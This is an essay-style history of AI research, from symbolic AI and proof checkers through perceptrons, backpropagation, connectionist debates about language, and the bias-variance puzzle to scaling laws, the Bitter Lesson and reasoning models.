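Neural networks bypassed the claim that symbols are necessary. They now recognise faces and translate languages without a programmer defining symbols for noses or nouns, so the claim can no longer rest on the absence of rivals. But Newell and Simon made their claim about general intelligence, not single tasks. If Chen and his co-authors are right that language models already have human-level intelligence, these models could refute it. However, the models may also contain symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, and nobody understands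 large networks well enough to rule this out. The narrower claim that people use explicit symbols when they do algebra or plan a journey is much more defensible.

What happened to the claim that symbol manipulation is sufficient for intelligence depends on what counts as a symbol. In the broad sense that Touretzky and Pomerleau complained about, later researchers absorbed the claim, since anyone who hopes to get general intelligence from a neural network on a digital computer takes it for granted. In the narrower sense, in which people write down meaningful symbols and rules until the system is intelligent, later researchers bypassed it. Cyc's failure to reach intelligence this way in 33 years is discouraging but does not refute the claim. Writing rules is practical only in areas where the rules are few or already exist on paper, such as tax law.

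Of the methods of symbolic AI, search was absorbed most completely into later software. In 1968 the programmers of Shakey devised A*, a method for finding the shortest route on a map. It ranks each partial route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance still to go, and variants of it are now common in navigation software and video games. Planning programs that descend from work in the 1970s now schedule spacecraft and factories. AlphaGo searched a tree of moves, as earlier game programs had, but used neural networks to guide the search. IEEE Spectrum gives another example of combining the two approaches, a robot hand from OpenAI that solved a Rubik's cube using neural networks and symbolic AI.

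Formal logic has had a revival in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, is a physical symbol system in its purest form. The theorem and its proof are both expressions in a formal language, and a small program checks by fixed rules whether the proof establishes the theorem. For a long time few mathematicians used proof checkers, because writing a proof in such detail is tedious. Language models can now do much of the writing, but they also make convincing mistakes, so an automatic check is very useful.

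In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had learned to write proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion program solved a fourth. In 2026 AI developers still use Lean to check their models' proofs. Newell and Simon described the same arrangement fifty years earlier, with a generator that proposes candidates and a test that identifies a solution. The generator now learns its heuristics from examples and practice. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For AlphaProof, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, much as they had once prepared the formulas for GPS.

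## The abandonment and return of neural networks

The neural networks that guide AlphaGo and AlphaProof descend from the perceptron, a learning machine that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began to develop in 1957. The perceptron made people widely aware of connectionism, the approach that explains or builds intelligence using networks of simple units with learned connection strengths. By the end of the 1960s nearly everyone had stopped working on such networks. They regained popularity in the late 1980s, lost it again, and became the dominant approach in the field after 2012. Researchers proved some limits of these networks, but nobody showed that networks in general cannot learn to do intelligent things.

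### The perceptron and exclusive-or

A unit in a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ and 0 if it doesn't. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

To train the unit, someone shows it examples with the right answers. The learning rule raises the weights of the inputs that were on if the unit wrongly outputs 0, and lowers them if it wrongly outputs 1. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights can do the task, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. The US Navy paid for the work, and in 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

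Rosenblatt's guarantee is useful only if suitable weights exist. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit computes "and". But no weights will make it compute "exclusive-or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

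Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last row.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, shows with actual weights that adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. If only one input is on, the total is 1 and the output is 1. If both are on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output is 0.

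Researchers knew both the problem and this solution by 1961, but they had to choose the weights by hand. This was because Rosenblatt's rule corrects a unit by comparing its output with the right answer, and the examples don't include a right answer for a hidden unit.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these machines can compute. Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I, was more complicated than a single unit. Its grid of 400 light sensors fed 512 "association units" through fixed connections, and only the connections from those units to the eight output units changed as the machine learned. Such a machine can compute the exclusive-or of two points if some association unit is connected to both. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the picture an association unit has to be connected to.

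For some tasks, association units must be connected to far too many points. Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of points are lit. To compute parity, at least one association unit must be connected to the entire grid. To tell whether a figure on a grid of 100 by 100 points is all in one piece, association units must be connected to many hundreds of points each. The perceptron was attractive because it combined many small pieces of local evidence, and a unit connected to the entire grid loses that advantage.

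Minsky and Papert also proved that no perceptron can recognise connected figures if each association unit sees only a small region. The proof is the exclusive-or argument on a larger scale. They drew a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two. No association unit can see both ends, so each change adds its own fixed amount to the total. Either change alone must push the total over the threshold. Both together push it further over, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

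These theorems are correct, but they apply only to perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalls that many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". More than half of it was about what perceptrons can do. He blames a habit among AI researchers of looking for one mechanism that explains all intelligence, since people who expect a mechanism to do everything will take any limit as a failure of the whole approach. He also admits to some hostility, because he and Minsky thought connectionists were wasting research money. The misreading still appears in Zhang (2023), *A Historical Interaction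 Between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, which attributes to Minsky and Papert the view that perceptrons could not compute exclusive-or "even with multiple layers". A single hidden unit is enough to compute it.

### Why researchers left

Two of the main American groups had given up on neural networks by about 1966, before the book appeared, which is another problem with the story that it killed the field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had tried to train networks with two adjustable layers but never found a general method. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded," he told Olazaran. Widrow turned to antennas that adapt to suppress jamming, and engineers used the learning rule from his single-layer networks in modems and in echo cancellers for telephone lines. At the Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's group was running out of money and ideas. It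 hired a former student of Minsky's, who taught the group the programming language of symbolic AI, and went on to build the robot Shakey.

Rosenblatt continued his work, but he could not get the large sums that ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could spend. He died in a boating accident in 1971. The year before, his colleague David Block had published a reply to *Perceptrons*. Block pointed out that people can't see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and often can't tell at a glance whether a complicated figure is in one piece, so failing at these tasks doesn't count against a model of human perception. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a machine that can do the tasks, and Minsky and Papert had noted that simple conventional programs can do them.

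Olazaran concludes that nothing in the criticism was intrinsically compelling, and that the connectionists lost because they lacked funding and allies. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official account of the debate was itself a product of symbolic AI's rise to dominance. Olazaran explains the misreading well but gives too little weight to the technical problem that Widrow described. More money would have paid for more attempts to train a second layer, but nobody in the 1960s had a method that worked, so the researchers who left neural networks had a good reason to.

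### Backpropagation

A method for training hidden units has to work out how much each one contributed to the error. Backpropagation does this with calculus. It can't use a hard threshold, because a tiny change to a weight usually makes no difference to the output. Each unit instead produces a smooth value between 0 and 1, commonly σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its weighted total. Training then repeats four steps:

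1. Run an example through the network and record what every unit produces.
2. Compare the output with the right answer to get an error signal δ for each output unit.
3. Pass the signal backwards. For a hidden unit j, δⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖδₖ, where wⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to a later unit k, and σ′ is the slope of σ.
4. Change each weight into unit j by −ηδⱼxᵢ, where xᵢ is the signal that the connection carried and η is a small step size.

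Suppose a hidden unit is connected to the output by a weight of −2, as in the exclusive-or network, and the output is too high. The negative weight reverses the sign of the error signal, so the hidden unit's incoming weights change to make it more active, which lowers the output.

Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, which got little attention. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in *Nature*, and it quickly became popular. The same year, Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which became the manifesto of the new connectionism. The book described a network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations, 558 of each of the four cases.

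Papert was unimpressed by how slowly it learned. He pointed out that the new demonstrations ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970, so better hardware could not explain the revival. He attributed the revival to cultural trends, including excitement about biology and supercomputers and a growing taste for holistic ideas. He also warned that all the evidence came from toy problems and that networks "scale very badly".

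The twelve years between Werbos's thesis and the paper in *Nature* support Papert's view that technique alone does not explain the timing of the revival. But the revival also had a technical cause, because backpropagation provided the way to train hidden units that Widrow and Rosen had lacked. Researchers accepted backpropagation because it usually worked, although it never met the standard that Minsky and Papert had set, a guarantee like Rosenblatt's. It can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even when much better weights exist.

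### The past tense as a test

The 1986 book also contained a network that started a long argument about language. The English past tense seems to be a clear case of people following a rule, "add -ed". Children often say "came" at first, then "comed", and later "came" again. The usual explanation was that they memorise "came", discover the rule, apply it too widely and finally learn the exceptions.

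Rumelhart and McClelland's network had no such rule. They represented each verb by its overlapping triples of sounds, so that "cat" would be start-c-a, c-a-t and a-t-end, and then by phonetic features of those triples. A single layer of adjustable weights connected the features of a verb to the features of its past tense. They first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it learned to produce "came". When they added 410 more verbs, most of them regular, it began to make errors like "comed", but later recovered. They tested it on 86 less common verbs that it had not been trained on. Many of its answers were plausible, but it also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

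Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, go through its main objections:

- The network preferred the right form for only about 67 per cent of verbs, and it made mistakes that children rarely make, such as "ated" for "ate" and "pang" for "pinged".
- Triples lose information. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight"), which contain exactly the same triples, while "slit" and "silt" have none in common.
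- The childlike pattern of errors came from the change in the training verbs. The proportion of regular verbs that children hear stays constant.
- The network could just as easily learn to reverse every word, which no human language does.

Pinker and Prince proposed that people form regular past tenses by rule and retrieve irregular ones from memory. Many linguists concluded from their critique that neural networks in general were no good as models of language. Only the last of their objections is about what networks can learn, and the others could be faults of one early design.

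Kirov and Cotterell tested this with a type of network that engineers had developed for translation. It reads a verb one sound at a time and produces the past tense the same way, so it doesn't need triples. They used 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular, and kept a fifth of them out of training. For comparison, they ran a program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules from examples and gives each rule a confidence score.

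| Verbs answered correctly | Rule learner | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, not seen in training | 100% | 98.9% |
| Irregular, seen in training | 0% | 97.6% |
| Irregular, not seen in training | 0% | 28.6% |

The network made no blends like "ated". When it got an unfamiliar irregular verb wrong, it gave a regular form such as "throwed", as a person who had never seen the verb might. During training it alternated between "clung" and "clinged" before settling on "clung", although the mix of verbs it was trained on never changed. This resembles the way children go back and forth on individual verbs, but the network did not show the overall dip in accuracy that Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed. The results refute the claim that networks can't learn the past tense.

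Whether people learn the past tense in the same way is a harder question. Albright and Hayes had asked adults for the past tense of invented verbs such as "rife" and "spling". Kirov and Cotterell found that their network's probabilities matched the adults' choices slightly better than the rule learner's scores did. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same design repeatedly from different random starting weights. Every network learned the real verbs, but for regular forms the correlation with human answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Kirov and Cotterell had reported 0.48 from a single network.

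Corkery and colleagues also treated 50 trained networks as 50 speakers and pooled their answers. The rule learner still fitted the human data best on six of eight measures. Networks trained only briefly matched people better, but they got just 6.5 per cent of the real irregular verbs right, so they were not reasonable models of an adult speaker.

These results don't vindicate Pinker and Prince either. The rule learner never ranked an irregular form first, even for verbs it had been trained on. It also matches people's behavior partly because its regular rules vary in strength, while Pinker and Prince thought the regular rule was all or nothing. English is a poor language for settling the matter because its regular ending is also by far the most common one, so a learner that just copies the majority looks as if it knows the rule. German plurals have no majority ending, and *Inflecting when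 there's no majority* (2020) reports that networks of this type have limitations as models of German speakers too.

### The argument from systematic thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument in 1988. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and held that human thought has it throughout. If thoughts are made of symbols, this is easy to explain, because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. But one can build a network in which a single unit stands for "John loves Mary" and no part of it stands for John. Such a network could have one thought without being able to have the other, so connectionism does not explain why human thought is systematic.

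A connectionist could build a network whose patterns have parts and whose processing depends on how those parts are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such a network would be a symbol system built from connectionist units. Connectionism would then describe the hardware that runs the mind's symbol system, and would not be a rival theory of thought.

One weakness of the argument is that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Both sides therefore need an extra assumption about how the system is organised, and for networks it could be that they learned that organisation.

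In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni examined the dispute experimentally by training networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. One network learned "jump" by itself but saw other verbs in many combinations. As Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected, it correctly translated only about 1 per cent of new commands containing "jump".

In 2023 Lake and Baroni got a very different result with a standard Transformer by changing how they trained it. They gave it a long series of small puzzles, each with its own made-up vocabulary. In one puzzle, "dax" might mean a red dot and "fep" might mean "do that three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red dots. Since the meanings kept changing, the network could not succeed by memorising them and had to learn how to combine words. On new puzzles, the network and a group of adults each gave the systematic answer about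 four times out of five, and they made similar kinds of mistakes. The network still failed on sentences with more complex structures than those it had trained on.

The 2023 experiment refutes the claim that an ordinary network can't behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the training was designed to produce systematic behaviour, so the result doesn't explain why every human mind is systematic. They could also reply that the trained network may contain symbols. But if a network can learn to be systematic, the fact that people are systematic is no longer good evidence against connectionism.

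### What changed by 2012

Neural networks had meanwhile gone out of fashion again. In the 1990s and 2000s many researchers preferred methods like support vector machines, which had better mathematical guarantees and did well with little data. Networks with many layers were hard to train, partly because the error signal is multiplied by the slope of σ at each layer as it passes backwards. That slope is never more than 1/4, so over ten layers the signal can shrink by a factor of about a million unless large weights make up for it.

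Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition by about ten percentage points. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors across an entire image. Yann LeCun and colleagues had already used backpropagation to train a network with the same basic design to read handwritten digits in 1989.

| | LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 |
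|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | About 1.2 million |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Adjustable parameters | 9,760 | About 60 million |
| Training time | 3 days on a workstation | 5 to 6 days on two graphics processors |

The images came from a project led by Fei-Fei Li, whose team had paid online workers to label millions of photographs from the web. The graphics processors had been developed for video games, which also require many multiplications at once. Krizhevsky's team also used some newer techniques. Their units output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so an active unit has a slope of 1, which does not shrink the error signal. During training, they randomly switched off half the units in some layers, which made it harder for the network to memorise the photographs.

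Papert's warning about scale was reasonable in 1988, when all the evidence came from toy problems, but it turned out to be wrong. Choosing support vector machines in 2000 was also reasonable, given the data and computers people had. The comparison with neural networks was sound for small data sets, but it stopped being a good guide once large ones were available.

### What language models show about human language

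Language models have reopened the argument over the past tense on a much larger scale. They almost always produce grammatical English, though nobody wrote the rules of grammar into them. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) argues that this tells linguists something about how language can be learned and processed, but does not replace linguistic theory. This seems right, since a working model proves that a kind of learning is possible, but not that children learn that way.

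A child hears perhaps 100 million words by her early teens, while developers train large language models on trillions. Researchers have therefore trained small models on 100 million words or fewer, and these still learn a good deal of grammar. That weakens the claim that children could not learn grammar without innate rules, though the models still make more mistakes than children on some constructions.

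Chen and his co-authors argued in 2026 that a machine can be intelligent without working like a human mind. If so, the fluency of language models is weak evidence about people, and linguists need to look at which patterns the models learn easily and which they don't. This revives Pinker and Prince's objection that a network could learn to reverse every word. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on altered versions that no human community would speak. In some, the words were in reverse or random order, and in others a verb's ending appeared exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, which suggests that they share some human learning biases.

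Imry Ziv, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir disputed this in 2025, after testing more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases the model learned the impossible version as easily as the real one, and they found no measure that reliably separated real languages from impossible ones. If their result holds up, the restrictions on human languages must come from something these models lack. That could be an innate grammar, as Chomsky thinks, or the limits of human memory or the demands of conversation.

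## How size and computing power came to explain learning

The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had about 50 adjustable parameters for every photograph in its training set. Statistics textbooks warned against such ratios because a program with so many parameters per example can fit chance details in its training data and then do badly on new cases, a fault called overfitting. Ten years later, most developers expected a larger network, trained on more data with more computing power, to make fewer errors. The mathematics in the textbooks held up better than the advice people had drawn from it.

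### Bias and variance

Suppose a program has to predict a number y from an input x, and y = f(x) + noise, where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². A researcher trains the program on a random sample of examples and gets a prediction h(x). Another sample would have given a somewhat different prediction. Over many samples, the average squared error is

E[(y − h(x))²] = (E[h(x)] − f(x))² + E[(h(x) − E[h(x)])²] + σ²

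The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the predictions scatter around their own average. The third is the noise, which no program can remove. The cross terms drop out because the scatter and the noise each average to zero.

Here are three programs for a case in which the true value is 10 and there is no noise:

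| Program | Predictions from four training samples | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| B | 6, 9, 11, 14 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| C | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One program may behave like a straight line fitted to curved data, and another like a wiggly curve that passes through every example. Textbooks taught that adding parameters makes a program less like the line and more like the wiggly curve. On this view, bias falls, variance rises, and the error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve, so the best program has a moderate number of parameters.

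There was good evidence for the trade-off. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) lists experiments that show it in decision trees, polynomials and several other methods. In ordinary linear regression, the variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as long as there are fewer parameters than examples. But the trade-off does not follow from the equation itself, which permits program C, with its low bias and low variance.

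Stuart Geman and colleagues made the bias-variance trade-off famous in machine learning with a 1992 paper in which they claimed that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". In their own tests, however, larger neural networks had lower variance. They attributed this to problems with training and kept the claim, much as Kuhn said scientists treat most anomalies. When Neal measured modern networks, both bias and variance fell as the networks got wider.

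A second argument for small programs came from theorems about how far the error on new cases can exceed the error on the training examples. In a simple version, a learning method chooses from a set of |H| possible programs using m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

The more programs there are to choose from, the more likely one of them is to fit the examples by luck. A network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each can be any of about 2 to the power of 53 million programs. With 50,000 examples, the square root comes to about 19, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 1,900 per cent, which is true but useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. More refined versions replace |H| with better measures of the set's flexibility, but for large networks they usually gave useless guarantees too.

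### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network of that size on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained the same network again with the same settings.

| Labels | Regularisers | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
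|---|---|---|---|
| True | On | 100% | 89% |
| True | Off | 100% | 86% |
| Random | Off | 100% | 10% |

Regularisers are techniques that discourage a close fit, such as penalising large weights or randomly cropping the images. Turning them off lowered accuracy on new images by only about three percentage points, so they could not be the main reason the network did well on those images. Random labels gave the network nothing to learn, so it did no better on new images than guessing. Yet it memorised all 50,000 labels, and training took only slightly longer than with the correct ones. On ImageNet, a larger network memorised 95 per cent of more than a million random labels.

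The network, its size and the training method were the same for true and random labels, so none of these alone could explain the good performance on true labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a small set of programs could not have fitted the random labels. This is an objection to one possible defence of the textbook view, that training reaches only a small part of what a network could express.

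Their paper also explains why more data would not make this kind of guarantee work. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random, in both the training set and the test set. Even the best program will disagree with 10 per cent of new labels. A program that fits its training examples perfectly has a training error of zero, so the gap between its training error and its test error is at least ten points, however many examples there are. A guarantee that this gap shrinks towards zero therefore cannot apply to such programs.

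### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) tested what happens to the textbook curve beyond the point of a perfect fit. They trained programs on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each program gave its answer as a weighted sum of features, which were fixed functions of the image. The researchers varied the number of features. As the number grew, the error on new images first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough for a program to fit every example exactly. With still more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. The researchers called this pattern double descent.

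At the peak, essentially one set of weights fits all the examples, and those weights may have to be extreme. With more features, many sets fit, and the experiment's method picks the one with the smallest weights overall, which tends to give a smoother function. In a simple case with ten data points, a measure of the weights' size fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks and in averages of many decision trees. They estimated that to fit its training set perfectly, a network needs roughly as many parameters as the number of examples times the number of classes. For ImageNet this is about a billion, more than many networks had, so they thought the U-shaped curve was still the better guide there. The estimate is rough, since Zhang and colleagues' network came close to memorising ImageNet with far fewer parameters.

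The second descent had also been observed earlier than most readers realised. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from 1989 onwards, including a 1998 paper on improving a classifier by adding redundant features. Like Geman's finding of falling variance, these results had little effect on what students learned.

The equation for bias and variance still holds because it is algebra. The inference that more parameters eventually do harm now applies only below the point of perfect fit, or in methods with no tendency to choose well among the programs that fit. The theorems also still hold. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, they give conditions that guarantee success, but a program can succeed without meeting them.

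### Whether older theory already explained this

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that deep learning did not require anyone to rethink how learning works. He fits data with a polynomial of degree 150, but adds a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a line, the polynomial uses only its lowest powers and fits a line. If the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits the noise exactly. So a method from elementary statistics can memorise noise and still do well on data with a pattern. More generally, Wilson recommends using a very flexible program with a mild preference for simple solutions.

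He also argues that a theorem from before the deep-learning era covers these cases. The theorem replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the weight the researcher assigns to program h before seeing the data. If she gives more weight to programs with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the length in bits of the trained network's compressed file. The penalty then depends on the program that training found rather than on the number of programs it might have found.

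With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to 2,000 bits gets a penalty of about 12 percentage points. Random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that has memorised them can't be compressed much below that. Its penalty is over 100 points, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee. Wilson reports that researchers have used such methods to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6 per cent on Zhang and colleagues' set of photographs.

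Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this leaves the main thing unexplained. The guarantee is good only if the trained network is compressible, and that depends on the data. They know of no theorem showing that simple programs predict well in general. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so "simple" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the language. Counting parameters doesn't solve this problem, because the family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter but can fit arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points.

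Wilson is right that the older theory can distinguish the two halves of the random-label experiment, as Zhang and colleagues had said any good measure should. This revived a neglected part of statistics. But the theorem gives a guarantee about a particular network after training. It doesn't explain why photographs and sentences contain patterns that networks can compress, or why training finds them. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that the training method itself favours solutions with small weights. Wilson doubts this is essential, because researchers have also got competitive results in some tests by trying random weights until a set fitted the examples. He thinks larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions, and calls the reason an open question.

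### Scaling laws

These results removed a reason to keep networks small, but they didn't show how large to make one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models and measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the actual next piece of text a higher probability. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computing power, and the shape of the network made little difference. They fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to these trends. Ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11 per cent if nothing else limited the model.

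Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as the amount of computation raised to the power of 0.73. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and reported an exponent of about 0.5 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

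| Advice | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the computing power: model size | × 5.4 | × 3.2 |
| 10 times the computing power: text | × 1.9 | × 3.2 |
| 1,000 times the computing power: model size | × 155 | × 32 |
| 1,000 times the computing power: text | × 6.5 | × 32 |

The figures in the first row are 10 to the power of 0.73 and 10 to the power of 0.5. The difference is modest at ten times the computing budget but widens as the budget grows, and developers were increasing their budgets by much more than tenfold. DeepMind had trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With about the same computing power, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher.

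One of the formulas that Hoffmann's team fitted shows what Gopher lacked:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates how unpredictable text is even to a perfect model, so it resembles the noise in the equation for bias and variance. For Gopher, the second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little text. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.08 and 0.16.

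Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier result on the way Kaplan's team had scheduled the size of the training steps. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy in 2024 and found other causes, including a failure to count the computation in a network's last layer. The same year, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, showed that the constants in Hoffmann's formula fit his team's own data poorly. Their corrected version still supported increasing model size and the amount of training text at about the same rate. Kaplan's advice on model size was refuted, but the idea of a smooth formula survived. Researchers could settle the question within a few years because Kaplan's claim was numerical, unlike most of the models in AI's history.

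Developers soon departed from Hoffmann's advice too. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, but in 2024 Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. A small model takes less computing power to run, and Hoffmann's team had counted only the computing power used in training. Their advice therefore applies only when training uses most of the total.

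Scaling laws and double descent also apply to different cases. Large language models often have fewer parameters than training tokens and don't fit their training text perfectly, so they are usually not in the region where Belkin and colleagues saw the second descent. Researchers also can't tell from a smooth fall in loss which tasks a model will be able to do.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems. This is satisfying and helps at first, he wrote, but progress then stalls. He argued that general methods that use more computing power, through search or learning, eventually win by a large margin. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge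 of words and the human vocal tract.

This argument from history relies on computing power continuing to get cheaper or budgets continuing to grow, and both happened. According to OpenAI figures that Dotan and Milli cite, the computing power behind the most notable systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. Later counts by Epoch AI put the doubling time after 2012 nearer six months. Many researchers had not expected size to matter so much. When Jia Deng and his colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009, some asked why anyone would try thousands of kinds of object before a program could recognise one kind well.

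Rodney Brooks, whose robots worked without a central model, replied to Sutton within a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that people were still applying their ingenuity, but to different parts of the work. They designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and others labelled the photographs. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper as quickly as before. Sutton's own examples relied on human knowledge more than they appear to, since a grandmaster helped to tune Deep Blue and AlphaGo started by learning from human games.

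Later results mostly supported Sutton on design. AlphaZero was trained without the human games and played better than its predecessor. Vision Transformers have much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks, yet Wilson reports that after training they can be even more consistent when an object moves across the image. He also describes networks that favour a symmetry, such as treating a rotated molecule as the same molecule, without being forced to obey it. These often do as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better when the symmetry is only approximate.

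Brooks's point about data is harder to dismiss. Built-in knowledge is most valuable when examples are scarce, as Max Welling, another machine-learning researcher, argued in the same year. A company that has 200 scans of a rare disease can't wait for a general method to eventually work better. The lesson is also hard to refute because it sets no deadline, so any success of built-in knowledge may turn out to be temporary. And Sutton picked fields in which methods that rely on computing power had already succeeded. A fair test would also count the general methods that used a lot of computing power and failed.

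Many people took the success of language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, but Sutton disagreed. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models imitate what people have written, have no real goal in the world and don't learn from the consequences of their actions. In his view, they use massive computing power but also depend on a vast stock of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the lesson. His view is consistent with the essay. But Sutton and the essay's most enthusiastic readers applied it to the same systems and reached opposite conclusions, which shows that the essay doesn't single out one method.

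### Computing power spent on answers

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas concern training. Game programs had always used computing power to search for each move as well. In 2021, Andy Jones measured how far training could replace this search in programs that played the board game Hex. For every tenfold increase in training, a program could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search during play.

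OpenAI's o1 brought something similar to language models in September 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such "reasoning models" to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Producing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about a hundred times as much computation as 100. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each problem, 83 per cent by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000.

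The gains are real but take much more computation. Increasing the number of attempts from one to 1,000 solved about three more problems on a 15-problem exam. It also required a way to pick out the right answer, which is easier in mathematics than in, say, writing a business plan.

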